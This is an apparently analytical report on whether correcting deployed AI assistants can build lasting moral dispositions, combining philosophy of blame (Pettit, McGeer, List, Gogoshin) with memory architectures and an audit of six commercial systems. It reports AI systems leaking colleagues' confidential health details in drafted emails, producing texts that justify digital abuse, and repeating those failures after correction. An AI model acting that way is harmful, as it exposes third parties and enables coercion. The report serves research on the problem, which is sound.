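# Whether moral correction can build lasting dispositions in deployed AI systems

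## The developmental argument and the places where a deployed model can keep a lesson

Moral correction means telling an agent that what it did was wrong, and why, so that it will act better. Parents correct children long before the children are fully answerable for what they do. The philosopher Philip Pettit gave an example in his 2007 article *Responsibility Incorporated*. The parents of a teenager who is giving a party doubt that he is fit to be held responsible for how it goes, but they hold him responsible anyway because they expect that doing so will help him become fit. Pettit was interested in corporations and loose groups, and he extended the idea to them.

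The developmental rationale behind the parents' conduct is that holding an agent responsible is right because it helps the agent acquire the capacities that responsibility requires. People now correct AI assistants too, often in the words they would use with a colleague. But the rationale requires a learner that retains the lesson, and the language models behind these assistants usually start each conversation unchanged by the last. Either the rationale fails for these models, or some other part of the system has to retain the lesson.

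### Development, desert and deterrence

The parents' reason is easy to confuse with two others, desert and deterrence. On the desert view, the boy merits blame because he let his guests wreck the neighbour's fence and knew better, whether or not the blame does any good. Deterrence, like development, is about the future, but it works through sanctions. If a wrecked fence costs him a month's allowance, he has a motive to protect the fence without needing any view about what he owes the neighbour.

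Suppose he will forget the whole conversation by Monday. The argument from desert still holds, because he still did what he did. A threat made before the party could still have kept him in line during it. But the developmental argument fails, because it depends on the conversation changing what he is like afterwards.

In *Scaffolding Agency*, McGeer (2018) argues that blame can help build a capacity that it seems to presuppose. Blame calls for an explanation, a justification or, failing those, an admission that the wrongdoer missed a moral reason. Someone who regrets the lapse undertakes to do better, and so becomes more sensitive to reasons of that sort. The other person then forgives, which strengthens the wrongdoer's confidence in the enlarged capacity. If the accused responds with indignation instead, the two have to work out which of them missed something. McGeer calls attitudes like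 blame proleptic, meaning that they help to bring about what they presuppose.

The account depends on treating responsiveness to moral reasons as a skill rather than a fixed property like the fragility of a glass. Skills come in degrees, grow with practice and feedback, and decline without them. McGeer borrows Gilbert Ryle's remark that a person exercising a skill "is still learning". An agent therefore needs to be open to shaping by other people's reactions, even if it does not yet respond reliably to moral reasons when it acts. This is easier to meet than a requirement of reliability, but shaping takes time and its effects have to last. McGeer keeps the idea of desert but recasts it as the question of whether an agent deserves the feedback that would help it improve, so development and desert are less clearly separate than the party example suggests. Even on McGeer's version, exhortation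 would seem pointless if nothing of it stayed with the agent.

Moral correction should leave the agent with a lasting disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way for a certain reason. The tendency has to outlast the occasion on which the agent learned it. The reason matters because a boy who keeps the music down only while his father's car is in the drive has a disposition of a sort, but not the one his parents wanted.

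### What a correction does to a language model

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time calculating from the text so far how probable every possible next piece is. The calculation uses a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these by repeatedly comparing the model's predictions with real text and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds adjust them again, using examples of good conduct or people's ratings of answers. The developer then normally freezes the weights and serves the same model to everyone.

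Once a deployed model's weights are fixed, its replies differ only because their contexts differ, apart from some randomness in the choice of words. The context is the text the model can read while producing a reply, including the conversation so far. A session is one conversation or task, begun with a fresh context. Write P(y | x; θ) for the probability of a reply y given a context x and weights θ. When a user adds a correction c, the model computes P(y | x, c; θ), which may favour much better replies. In the next session, the model computes P(y | x′; θ), where the new context x′ does not include the correction and the weights θ are unchanged.

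*Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) points out that a standard model's internal state disappears once it has finished generating, and no mechanism carries information into the next session. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) note that a model can often interpret a complaint and revise its answer, but the improvement does not carry over to other dialogues unless someone makes a persistent update.

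A deployed model can keep the lesson in two ways. Its later contexts can include the correction c or a summary of it, or the model can be given new weights θ′ for which P(y | x; θ′) is close to P(y | x, c; θ), so that it acts without the correction much as it would have acted with it. Li and colleagues train models towards roughly this match for part of what users say.

### An email that reveals too much

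Suppose Maria asks an assistant to draft an email telling a client that a report will be late. Earlier in the conversation, she mentioned that Tom, the colleague writing the report, is having chemotherapy. The assistant tells the client in the draft that Tom's treatment caused the delay. Maria objects that this was wrong because Tom told her in confidence and the client doesn't need to know. The assistant apologises and rewrites the email to say only that the report will arrive on Friday.

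Real systems make this sort of mistake. *Capable but Careless* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had to turn a to-do list into a short update that included Claire and a time on Saturday. The text it produced for sharing also contained the user's reminder to ask a dermatologist about a follow-up biopsy. The grading material for *HEAMS* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, includes an emailed summary of therapy methods that names a client and mentions her intrusive thoughts.

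Maria's reason for objecting is close to what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) summarizes the theory as saying that the norms for passing on information depend on the type of information, the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, and the terms under which it is passed on. Under this theory, passing information on violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies the theory to a similar case, in which a user tells an assistant about a medical matter to get health advice and the assistant later uses it in writing an email to a colleague. Maria did not object to the mention of illness itself, so the lesson worth keeping from her complaint is about confidences and the settings in which people share them, with Tom's chemotherapy as one example.

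### Where the lesson could stay

Maria's full words, including her reason, stay in the current context, and every later reply in the session can draw on them. The user, the developer and even the author of a web page that the assistant opens can all add text to this context. The next session starts without any of it. Systems also keep a cache of intermediate calculations to avoid reprocessing the conversation at every step. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory methods, classes this cache as working memory unless a system stores it and reuses it across sessions, in which case it becomes long-term memory.

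External memory is notes or transcripts that a system stores outside the weights and adds to the context of later sessions. Maria can ask for a note, but systems create most notes without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them on its own. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that only 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates came from direct user commands.

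Automatic writing matters for moral correction because the process that writes the note also determines what lesson, if any, the model keeps. The note might read "do not share colleagues' health details", or it might read "Tom is having chemotherapy", which records the private fact without the lesson. The second outcome is plausible, since Dash found personal data, as European data-protection law defines it, in 28% of the entries, and *When Disability Disclosure Travels* adds that 35% of the users in that analysis had health-related information in saved memory.

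According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting only the chat may leave the memory in place. To erase the information, a user has to delete both, along with any other copies, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The "Don't mention this again" option reduces later references to the information but does not delete the source.

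A personal adapter is a small set of weights added for one user to a shared model that stays frozen. In a common design called LoRA, engineers train two thin matrices and add their product to a large frozen matrix of weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a typical thin pair (of rank 8) holds 65,536. The training service updates Maria's adapter using her conversations, and other people's assistants don't change.

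An adapter of this kind is not yet a memory because, as Han and colleagues note, training normally fixes it permanently, and it would also need rules for writing, combining, retrieving and rolling back updates. *RPMem* (2026) presents a system closer to a memory, in which added parameters accumulate information over sessions and remain usable when engineers replace the underlying model. Reusing the existing encoder gave an average score of 89.64% across replacement models, against 75.97% for equivalent components trained from scratch. Engineers can easily discard a whole adapter, but removing one lesson from it is much harder.

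Only the developer can change the shared weights, and a change there reaches every user. Maria can at most influence them indirectly, if her complaint is used to train a later version. Han and colleagues rate memory inside the model as the weakest kind for auditing and deletion. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) describes weight updates as costly to revise and vulnerable to interference and to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases what the model learned earlier. A lesson in the weights may therefore be hard to remove deliberately, but later training could still erase it unintentionally.

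The last place is the developer's instructions and policies. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes the text that the company supplies to its Claude models at the start of every conversation in its web, desktop and mobile apps. Anthropic updates this text periodically, but the updates do not apply to customers who use its API. Like Maria's own words, a system prompt is part of the model's context, but the developer writes it and supplies it again in each conversation. The developer also has policies that the model may never read, such as what staff count as a privacy failure and who handles complaints. Staff can erase an instruction or a policy by rewriting it. A policy can also outlast the model, in which case the learner is arguably the company.

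| Place | What remains of Maria's correction | Who puts it there | Whose emails it can change | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | Her full message, with the reason | Maria, by typing it | Hers, for the rest of the session | The end of the session |
| External memory | A short note about colleagues' health, or perhaps only about Tom | Maria on request, more often the memory software | Hers, whenever a later session retrieves the note | Deleting the note and the original chat |
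| Personal adapter | A shift in her added weights towards leaving such details out | The service that trains the adapter | Hers, in every session that loads the adapter | Discarding the adapter, with everything else in it |
| Shared weights | At most a slight shift in the model, mixed with many other users' data | The developer | Every user's | Further training, or a return to an older version |
| Instructions and policies | A general rule about third parties' health information | Staff, if the complaint reaches them | Those of everyone whose product follows the rule | Staff rewriting or dropping the rule |

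### Four tests of whether the lesson took

One clean email the next day would be weak evidence of a lasting disposition. This report uses four tests. A change is persistent if it is still there in a fresh session, and it transfers if it reaches new cases where the reason for the correction also applies. It has the right scope if it stays out of cases where that reason doesn't apply, and it is robust if it survives pressure and later updates. Han and colleagues propose a partly similar list for memory inside a model, which includes persistence, interference, reversibility and locality, their term for something close to scope.

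Maria's assistant could pass some of these and fail others. It may handle every confidence correctly in the original session, while her explanation is still in context, but fail on persistence by mentioning Tom's illness again the next morning. In another case, external memory might hold the note "do not mention Tom's illness in emails". A week later the assistant leaves out the illness but drafts a calendar invitation explaining that Aisha is away for her divorce hearing, so the change has persisted but not transferred. A better note might not have helped, since many systems look up notes by their similarity to the current request, and a divorce has little in common with chemotherapy. *Beyond Disclosure* recommends that designers store and enforce the constraints of the original setting instead of relying on relevance alone.

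A lesson can also spread too far. The assistant might now leave health information out of every message it drafts. This would keep Tom's treatment and Aisha's back injury private, but if Maria asked for a note telling a caterer about her nut allergy, the assistant would leave out the allergy.

Li and colleagues sort feedback with this danger in mind. For a task x, they let V(x) be the set of replies that fully meet its requirements. Feedback is a "Fix" if every reply in V(x) has to satisfy it, and their method trains Fixes into the model's default behaviour. It is a "Spec" if only some of those replies satisfy it, and then it stays conditional. Feedback that gives no reliable direction for the task is "Null". Maria's demand to leave out the illness looks like a Fix, a wish for a warmer tone would be a Spec, and a request to book a table would be Null. But her demand is a Fix for the task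 of emailing this client. If Tom has asked her to send his insurer a letter about his sick pay, that letter may have to mention the illness. Sorting classifies her feedback for one task, and the model still has to generalise correctly about which later tasks are like it.

Robustness depends partly on what people say next. If the client writes back angrily and Maria tells the assistant to give them a proper reason this time, the assistant may mention the chemotherapy again. Robustness also depends on what the developer does next. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) finds that harmless-looking fine-tuning, a further and usually smaller round of training, can damage a model's handling of private information. One of its measures is a benchmark called CIMemories, which gives a model profiles with about 100 or more personal attributes each, sets it tasks such as writing to a landlord, and labels which attributes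 would be inappropriate to share. After fine-tuning for helpfulness, a model may mention an inheritance dispute unprompted in a visa application. Such an update could unintentionally undo Maria's lesson in the shared weights. It could also make a stored note less effective, because a changed model would be reading the same note.

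## Philosophical arguments over whether blame can develop a system that forgets

When Maria told the assistant that it had done wrong and explained why, she was holding it responsible, at least in form. The teenager's parents had a developmental reason for doing the same to their son. Whether Maria can borrow that reason depends on a short argument:

1. The developmental rationale justifies holding X responsible only if doing so tends to improve X's later capacities for responsibility.
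2. Holding X responsible improves X's later capacities only if it leaves a trace that X keeps.
3. Correcting a deployed language model leaves no trace that the model keeps.
4. So the developmental rationale does not justify holding a deployed language model responsible.

The conclusion follows only if X refers to the same thing in every line, which is harder to ensure with software than with a boy. The conclusion is also limited, since Maria could still correct the assistant just to get a better draft in the next minute.

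### What Pettit and McGeer require of the learner

Pettit set three conditions for an agent to be fit to be held responsible: it must face a choice whose options differ in value, be able to judge how they differ (which takes evidence as well as understanding), and be able to act on that judgement. An agent that completely fails any one condition is exempt from blame, while an agent that partly fails one has an excuse. The teenager partly fails the third, because he knows that loud music bothers the neighbours but is not yet good at acting on that knowledge at midnight.

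Memory is not one of the three conditions, so an agent that will forget everything by tomorrow could still meet all of them today. When the assistant drafted the email, it had the relevant kind of choice, and it could probably have classified a colleague's chemotherapy as private if someone had asked. Nobody had told it that Tom spoke in confidence, which might count as a partial excuse. Forgetting does not in itself make a model unfit to be held responsible, but it does block one way of becoming fit, so the objection matters most for systems that, like the teenager, fall somewhat short of the conditions.

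Pettit extended the rationale beyond individuals. He described some groups, including national peoples, as embryonic because they have members and a name but few of the procedures a corporation uses to make decisions and act on them. If outsiders treat such a group as answerable, its members may start to organise, object to what people do in the group's name and set up ways of checking those actions. The group may eventually become an agent that can answer for itself. In *Collective Responsibility, National Peoples, and the International Order*, Tinnevelt (2009) questions whether the step from corporations to embryonic groups succeeds.

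If it succeeds, premise 2 is too strict as stated. An embryonic group hardly exists as an agent when it is blamed, so its members have to remember the lesson until the group can. Someone defending the rationale for AI could likewise argue that a company's staff might remember Maria's complaint until they had built an assistant able to retain it. That argument depends on whether staff are related to a model as members are to a group, a question discussed again below.

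McGeer's account of skill raises a different kind of doubt about premise 2. McGeer borrows a remark from Ryle, who contrasts habits, in which each performance copies the one before, with skills, in which earlier performances modify later ones. By that standard, a frozen model has something like a skill within a session, where every reply can build on the conversation so far, but only a habit from one session to the next. But skills decline without feedback, so adults also depend on other people's continuing reactions, and it may seem unfair to demand that a model keep a lesson unaided. An assistant that was given Maria's rule again every morning would then be an extreme case of this ordinary dependence.

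The comparison fails for skills that have lapsed. McGeer observes that recovering a skill is easier than acquiring it was. Someone who spoke French as a child needs fewer lessons the second time because they retain some of what they learned. Reminders keep a frozen model's conduct in order, but the hundredth does exactly what the first did because their effects don't accumulate.

The phrase "you could have done otherwise" raises a similar problem. McGeer reads it more as encouragement than as a metaphysical claim. The speaker tells the wrongdoer that he has what it takes, and saying so helps make it true. When Maria says it to her assistant, it comes true within seconds, in the rewritten email, but she has to say it again the next day. McGeer also requires that the agent experience blame as moral address, and suspects that human emotions play a large part in this. A model might therefore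 fall outside the account for reasons unrelated to memory.

### Two routes from blame to changed behaviour

Altehenger and Menges attack premise 3 most directly, in *The point of blaming AI systems*. They accept that blame can change a machine's behaviour only if the machine has a feedback mechanism that registers blame as blame. They describe two ways to provide one. In the first, which they call classic reprogramming, the system registers a number of blaming responses and sends a signal. A human supervisor then assesses the responses and changes the system's priorities if the responses seem apt. In the second, the system trains on a large database of blame and then uses new instances of blame to update for itself what it treats as desirable. Altehenger and Menges see technical obstacles to both methods but no obstacle in principle, because registering blame and using it as feedback is just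 a form of learning.

They allow that few systems, or none, may ever have such mechanisms, so their argument leaves premise 3 true of an assistant with fixed weights and no stored notes. But they show that the premise's truth depends on how a system is built. This matters because the objection can easily look like a discovery about the nature of machines.

Altehenger and Menges suggest that machines could be easier to reform than people. Humans suffer from weakness of will, meaning they act against their own judgement of what is best. Altehenger and Menges argue that a machine will adapt its behaviour once it has completed the relevant learning. People also respond to blame by blaming back or looking for fault elsewhere, which a well-programmed system can avoid.

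Both suggestions are doubtful for language models. A model can explain confidentiality soundly in one reply and disclose a confidence in the next, which at least resembles weakness of will, and in the experiments described later, some corrections trained into a model's weights did not last. Blaming back with indignation is also sometimes justified, as McGeer allows. Suppose a manager scolds the assistant for refusing to reveal which applicant is pregnant. A system that never disputed blame would learn this lesson as readily as Maria's.

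### Blame for the benefit of those who hear it

Altehenger and Menges think that blaming machines can serve several functions even if it doesn't change the machines' behaviour. They reject retribution as a reason for blaming machines, partly because they find it hard to see how blame could harm a system that has no painful experiences. Their main example is a self-driving car that puts its passengers' quick arrival ahead of pedestrians' safety. Even if the car understands nothing, a pedestrian who condemns it protests, and so affirms that pedestrians' safety matters, and also signals to bystanders which norms he or she is committed to.

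A third function is conversation about right and wrong. People still discuss the crimes of American slaveholders, who are long dead and cannot explain themselves or improve. Altehenger and Menges argue that such discussion helps the living develop their capacity to respond to moral reasons, and that talking about what a machine did can help in the same way. They add managing relationships, a function they take from the philosopher Tim Scanlon. Someone whose butler draws up careless staff plans gives the job to another employee. Similarly, Maria might stop telling the assistant about her colleagues' lives. She can do this even if the assistant forgets what happened, as long as she remembers it.

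These points make the conclusion less important without denying a premise, because Maria can have good reasons to blame the assistant even if development is not one of them. The point about conversation also describes development, but with people as the learners. A trainee who overhears Maria explaining why the email was wrong may better handle the next thing told in confidence. If a looser rationale counted improvement in anyone who hears the blame, premise 1 would be false.

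The looser rationale would be hard to accept for a boy. If his parents scolded him only so that his sister would learn from it, they would owe him some other justification. Altehenger and Menges think this kind of moral complaint mostly doesn't apply to machines, since it depends on the harm that blame does to its target. In a footnote, they say that blaming a child may be permissible all things considered, perhaps because of its good consequences, without being fully appropriate, which would require the child to deserve it. So the looser rationale may suit a machine better than it suits the person for whom Pettit devised the original.

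Altehenger and Menges acknowledge that blaming a machine may draw attention away from the designer or company that is really at fault. They reply that the functions of blame provide only a pro tanto reason for blaming it, one that other considerations can outweigh. They add that sometimes no other agent is to blame, and that sometimes a victim needs a show of solidarity while the real culprit is out of reach. Those last two points don't help much in Maria's case, because an identifiable company built the assistant and Tom was not in the room.

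### Machines that can answer for themselves

Another response is to make machines fit to be held responsible from the start, which would make the developmental rationale unnecessary. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, adapts Pettit's conditions for responsibility into moral agency, knowledge and control, and sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet them. A system that met them might be what Pettit calls conversable, meaning that people could challenge its actions with moral reasons and get reasons in return. Pettit argues similarly in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that corporations are fit to be held responsible because they are conversable and conversable agents are fit to be held responsible.

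Conversability does not obviously require a memory of earlier conversations. A man who cannot form new memories can still understand when someone tells him that he is standing on her foot, and he can apologise and move. List's position is therefore compatible with all three premises. If a forgetful model is already fit to be held responsible, people may do so on that ground, but List's argument does not show that blaming an unfit model will help.

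Parents hold children responsible before they are fully fit for it, so that they become fit, but List's practical proposal requires fitness first. Regulators would permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, were fit to be held responsible for what the systems do. In a footnote to his parallel proposal for powerful organisations, List mentions the "developmental rationale" that he and Pettit had defended for groups. But requiring fitness before granting permission leaves no room for a system to become fit through blame. That seems right where the stakes are high, because a military drone's first mistake may kill someone, whereas a teenager can learn from wrecking a fence. The developmental rationale is better suited to low-stakes tasks such as handling emails.

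List suggests that builders could aim at fitness either by programming moral constraints into a system or by training it on a large set of moral decisions. Constraints are easier to verify in advance, while training is more likely to match human judgement. List also endorses Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", which would record a system's internal states as a flight recorder does for an aircraft. The box would keep a trace of misconduct, but investigators, not the system, would learn from it.

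Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, starts from how people hold one another responsible and looks for versions that could apply to machines. He distinguishes three kinds of responsibility, which concern an agent's character, its regard for others, and its judgements. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, explains that on this approach a system might lack regard for others and still be answerable for its judgements. Tigard also proposes designing machines that can tell users why they produced a given output. This meets an immediate demand for reasons but does not affect premise 3. He discusses possible moral development in AI, but admits that his mechanisms fall short of the robust responsibility that people ascribe to one another. In a later article, he says that AI is not a candidate for the same responsibility as humans, though human practices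 can adapt to it.

Some philosophers doubt that present systems can answer even in this reduced sense. Altehenger and Menges say that models such as ChatGPT cannot explain or justify how they reached their decisions, and that it is unclear whether they can ask for forgiveness. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that machines might have the relevant knowledge and control and still not be moral agents. The assistant gave Maria an apology and a better draft, but the reasons it stated may not be the ones that produced either, and an apology that sounds right is weak evidence that they are.

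### Why companies may be a poor model for machines

Much of the optimism about AI comes from comparing it with companies. One of Pettit's examples, which List retells, is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. Holding the company itself responsible would have closed that gap, and List argues that holding an AI system responsible might close similar gaps.

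Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez have argued against using corporate responsibility as a model for AI. List grants in footnotes that humans make up a group agent, whereas they typically only design an AI system and set it running, and that a company may respond to moral reasons only because some of its members do. Both points could support an objection like theirs. List replies that responsiveness to reasons matters at the level of the whole, and that a company and a machine could achieve it through different mechanisms.

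That reply may be good enough for fitness, but it is less convincing for development. When people blame a ferry company, some of its employees hear the blame and can rewrite the safety procedures. Those employees are part of the agent that improves. The same is true of the members of Pettit's embryonic groups, who remember the lesson until the group can. A language model has no members, and the engineers who might act on Maria's complaint belong to the company and, on List's own description, are outside the model. So the amendment to premise 2 that Pettit's extension suggested works for the company but not for the model, unless there is some reason to count the engineers' work as the model's own development.

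### Gogoshin's doubt about blame among humans

All these replies assume that blame teaches people, but Gogoshin disputes even that. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of the match, and the friend finds out and resents it. The promise already gave him a reason to leave the bar, whether or not the friend found out. The resentment adds an unpleasant experience to avoid next time, along with new obligations such as apologising. Gogoshin concludes that blame acts directly only on behaviour, by making wrongdoing unpleasant, and that in this respect "we are programming one another". Blame can even draw attention away from the moral reason, since a person who fears embarrassment may think mainly about the embarrassment.

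Gogoshin criticizes McGeer's account, among others. If people do come to act for moral reasons, Gogoshin attributes this mostly to influences other than blame, such as education, institutional support and material conditions. This argument undermines the rationale for withholding blame from models, independently of premise 1. If blame does not build moral capacities in teenagers, we cannot justify withholding it from models by saying that they would miss that benefit.

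Gogoshin's attack on blame is less complete than it sounds, because Gogoshin accepts that blame is necessary for moral development, since it communicates norms and prepares people to regulate themselves. Gogoshin denies only that blame is enough, or that it directly improves a person's responsiveness to moral reasons. Most parents could accept this, as they usually give a reason when they scold. Part of the case also rests on the fact that nobody can observe another person's reasons for acting. That makes it hard to tell whether blame has improved the person, but it does not show that blame has failed to do so.

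The argument may hold for people, but it does not show that blame can develop a model that forgets. Conditioning needs retention as much as moral understanding does, since Gogoshin describes conditioned behaviour as remaining after the stimulus has gone. Maria's displeasure therefore cannot condition a model with fixed weights, just as her reasons cannot persuade it permanently. Gogoshin uses a different argument to reach a more favourable conclusion about machines. If human practices demand only reliable compliance with moral norms, a robot that complies reliably is already responsible, although its compliance comes from its designers and not from blame.

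Maria's message reaches the assistant as text, and the useful part is what she says about Tom and confidences. Fear seems less likely to crowd out that reason in a model than in a boy, although training on people's ratings may teach a model to placate annoyed users whether or not they are right. Researchers, unlike parents, can also run the same case repeatedly from the same starting point, with Maria's reason included, left out or replaced by mere irritation, and compare the results. The comparison still measures behaviour, but it is better evidence than a single apology of whether the reason makes any difference.

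### Who the learner is

The next morning the assistant mentions Tom's illness again, and Maria types "I told you about this yesterday". It is unclear whether the assistant she told yesterday is the same one she is addressing now.

She certainly told the running instance, the particular process that produced yesterday's replies. It kept her correction in its context until the session ended, so premise 3 is false of it. In a long session, such as a day spent working through hundreds of emails, a correction at nine in the morning could improve everything the agent does until evening, and the developmental rationale would apply on a small scale. But parents hold a teenager responsible for the sake of decades of later conduct, and an instance has only hours. This morning's instance also had no part in yesterday's email, so she has reproached the wrong instance.

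If she told the model, premise 3 is true and the objection has its full force. The company might train a later version on complaints like hers. If it does so by adjusting the present weights, the later version is continuous with the earlier one, roughly as the boy at twenty is continuous with the boy at fifteen. If it trains a new network from scratch on data that include her complaint, the later version is more like a younger brother who has heard the story of the fence. In that case blame benefits a successor, but premise 1 requires a benefit to the one blamed.

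Maria probably uses "you" to mean the assistant she opens every day, rather than either of these. That assistant consists of a model and whatever notes it has about her. If one of those notes contains the lesson, premise 3 is false. Once the notes count as part of the learner, something in the learner does accumulate. The objection that a hundred reminders teach a frozen model no more than one applies only to the weights. A secretary who keeps a careful book of clients' wishes gets better at the job as the book fills up, and it would be odd to count only the changes in her brain. McGeer's view should make this easier to accept, since on that view moral capacities already depend heavily on feedback from outside the agent.

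The secretary, however, can also use judgement when she reads her book, and see that an entry about one client's illness bears on another's divorce. An assistant may retrieve the entry and miss the connection, or fail to retrieve it at all. On this answer, then, the objection depends on what the notes contain and how well a later session uses them, which are questions of fact rather than principle.

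Finally, Maria's complaint may have reached the developer, if someone there reads complaints. Premise 3 does not describe companies, which can keep lessons in policies, records and routines, though they also lose them. The problem here is with X. The inference from "blaming the assistant improves the company" to "the developmental rationale justifies blaming the assistant" switches from the company to the assistant. The improvement justifies holding the company responsible, and if Pettit is right that companies are conversable, the company is fit to be held responsible whether or not it improves. Maria may still have a good practical reason to complain in the chat window if the company collects complaints there.

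### Development or repair

Suppose the complaint does reach an engineer, who changes the assistant so that it stops disclosing illnesses. This is the reprogramming route that Altehenger and Menges describe. When drivers complain about faulty brakes and the manufacturer replaces them, nobody thinks the car has learned a lesson. The engineer's change may seem similar. If it is, the assistant has not developed, and the point of premise 3 still holds.

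A change that comes from outside can still count as moral development, because parents and schools also shape children from outside. Gogoshin points out that caretakers use sanctions and rewards well before a child can grasp the moral significance of its actions, and offer fuller explanations later. If this early training is part of moral development, an intervention that bypasses understanding can be too, at least when understanding follows.

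Whether the engineer is only repairing the model depends largely on the method. The engineer could add a filter that deletes medical terms from outgoing emails. The model would still produce the same drafts, and Maria's reason would play no part in the result, so this is repair in the same sense as fixing the brakes. The engineer could instead train the model, as Li and colleagues do, to give without Maria's correction the replies it gives when the correction is in its context. The engineer starts this process, but much of what the model learns comes from its own handling of her reason. A teacher similarly gets a pupil to do alone what he could previously do only with help.

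The filter and the trained model can also produce different results. The filter would let through an invitation that mentions Aisha's divorce hearing, and it would delete the nut allergy from a note to the caterer. If the trained model kept the hearing private and still told the caterer about the allergy, it would be responding to something close to the reason Maria gave. It would then make little sense to call the change a repair just because an engineer made it.

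Even so, it is not clear that blame itself would cause the improvement. The rationale is a reason for holding an agent responsible, but a neutral bug report would have prompted the engineer just as well as a reproach. By contrast, a neutral report to the teenager about the fence would leave out the demand that he answer for it, and on McGeer's account much of the development comes from answering. Blaming the model contributes nothing if the engineer makes all the changes. When training uses Maria's own words, her explanation contributes to the change, though her tone probably adds little. Moral correction includes the reason, so it is more plausible than blame as a way to develop a model.

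Correcting a deployed model still differs from raising a child, because parents expect to hand over the job. List makes the related point that although parents help to make their children who they are, an adult is a separate agent whose parents do not normally answer for what he does. As he grows up, the boy takes over more of his own correction, noticing lapses that nobody else saw and sometimes telling his parents that they are wrong. With a deployed model, the supervisor decides which complaints are apt and what to change, and has just as much to decide after the tenth round as after the first. Schools also decide what to teach, but their pupils eventually leave. An assistant that writes and revises its own notes has taken on a small part of the job, and the learning route that Altehenger and Menges describe would give it more. That route would also leave the developer with less control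 over which lessons the system keeps, and the system would learn from people like the manager who wanted to know about the pregnant applicant.

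## Tests of correction within one conversation and in the next

Researchers can test whether a correction affects later conversations by correcting a system, opening a new session and repeating the request. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, did this with six commercial systems that had written justifications of abuse, mostly by men against their partners.

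### Six systems corrected and asked again

In December 2025, Lyu and colleagues sent each system 1,600 fictional requests for a short first-person text justifying digital abuse, such as tracking a woman's phone or threatening to expose her private information. Four systems refused fewer than 1% of the requests, while ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%. A reply that contained the justification counted as a failure even if it also contained a warning.

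The researchers answered the failures with a fixed message in the same conversation. They wrote that the reply justified violating someone's consent, that it could enable coercion, and that the behaviour might be illegal under an EU directive on violence against women, and they told the system to recognise the harm instead. This counts as moral correction because it includes reasons as well as a reproach. The researchers then repeated the original requests in fresh sessions, without the correction, on the same day and seven days later.

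| System | Outputs corrected | Acknowledged the harm in the same conversation | Failed again the same day | Failed again after seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 2512 | 1,600 | 100% | At least 99% (pooled figure) | At least 99% (pooled figure) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1,597 | 100% | At least 99% (pooled figure) | At least 99% (pooled figure) |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 1,594 | 100% | At least 99% (pooled figure) | At least 99% (pooled figure) |
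| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,586 | 100% | At least 99% (pooled figure) | At least 99% (pooled figure) |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 142 | 100% | 137 of 142 (96.5%) | 140 of 142 (98.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 100% | 52 of 54 (96.3%) | 54 of 54 (100%) |

The correction asked for an acknowledgement, so the perfect acknowledgement rate shows only that the systems followed an instruction. The test within the conversation covered just the reply to the correction, so it doesn't show whether the systems would have refused a similar request a minute later.

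Some repeat rates are better supported than others. The supplement gives counts from rerun requests for ChatGPT and Claude, but only a pooled figure of at least 99% for the other four systems. It also lists failure rates over all 1,600 requests, such as 3.25% for Claude on the same day, but these are partly inferred. The researchers did not rerun the requests that ChatGPT and Claude had refused the first time. They assumed that the systems would refuse them again, because a correction in one session cannot affect another.

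That assumption leaves out chance. A model's output is partly random, so a request that is refused once may get through on a second try. If even 1% of the 1,546 requests that Claude refused did so, they would add about 15 failures to the 52 measured. The inferred rates are therefore probably somewhat low, though this doesn't affect the 96–100% recurrence among requests that had already gotten through.

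Chance may also explain the few improvements. Claude refused two of the 54 requests on the same day but failed on both a week later, and ChatGPT's refusals fell from five to two. The study had no comparison group in which the researchers repeated failed requests without correcting the model first, so even these small differences can't be credited to the correction.

Lyu and colleagues expected this result, since commercial systems do not update their weights from criticism in a conversation. The test was still useful because it checked how whole services behaved instead of inferring this from their design, and it found that the failures were stable. Someone who scolded one of these systems and came back the next week would almost certainly have seen the same behaviour.

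The researchers reached the systems through programming interfaces, with no system prompt and no history carried between sessions. The tests therefore excluded the memory features of consumer apps, which could have put a note about the correction into a later context. Seven days is also too short to reveal much about retraining. For a model that keeps no notes, the audit supports premise 3 of the argument against the developmental rationale, but this support doesn't extend to every assistant built on such a model.

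In a second intervention, the researchers moved much the same moral content into a preamble before each request. The preamble cited the directive and explained that texts supporting digital abuse would count as harmful. The six systems then refused 1,918 of 1,920 requests, including all 320 put to Mistral's model, which had refused nothing before. The systems could apply the norm when the text stating it was in their context. But every request in this test deserved refusal, so the test did not measure whether the preamble would also make the systems refuse legitimate requests, such as a woman's request for help writing about her own abuse.

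### How repeated instructions shift a model's answers

Research on moral self-correction helps explain why a model can change so quickly and then change back. Moral self-correction is a model's ability to improve a reply when someone gives it a general moral instruction, such as to avoid relying on stereotypes. Unlike Maria's complaint, such an instruction doesn't identify what was wrong with the reply.

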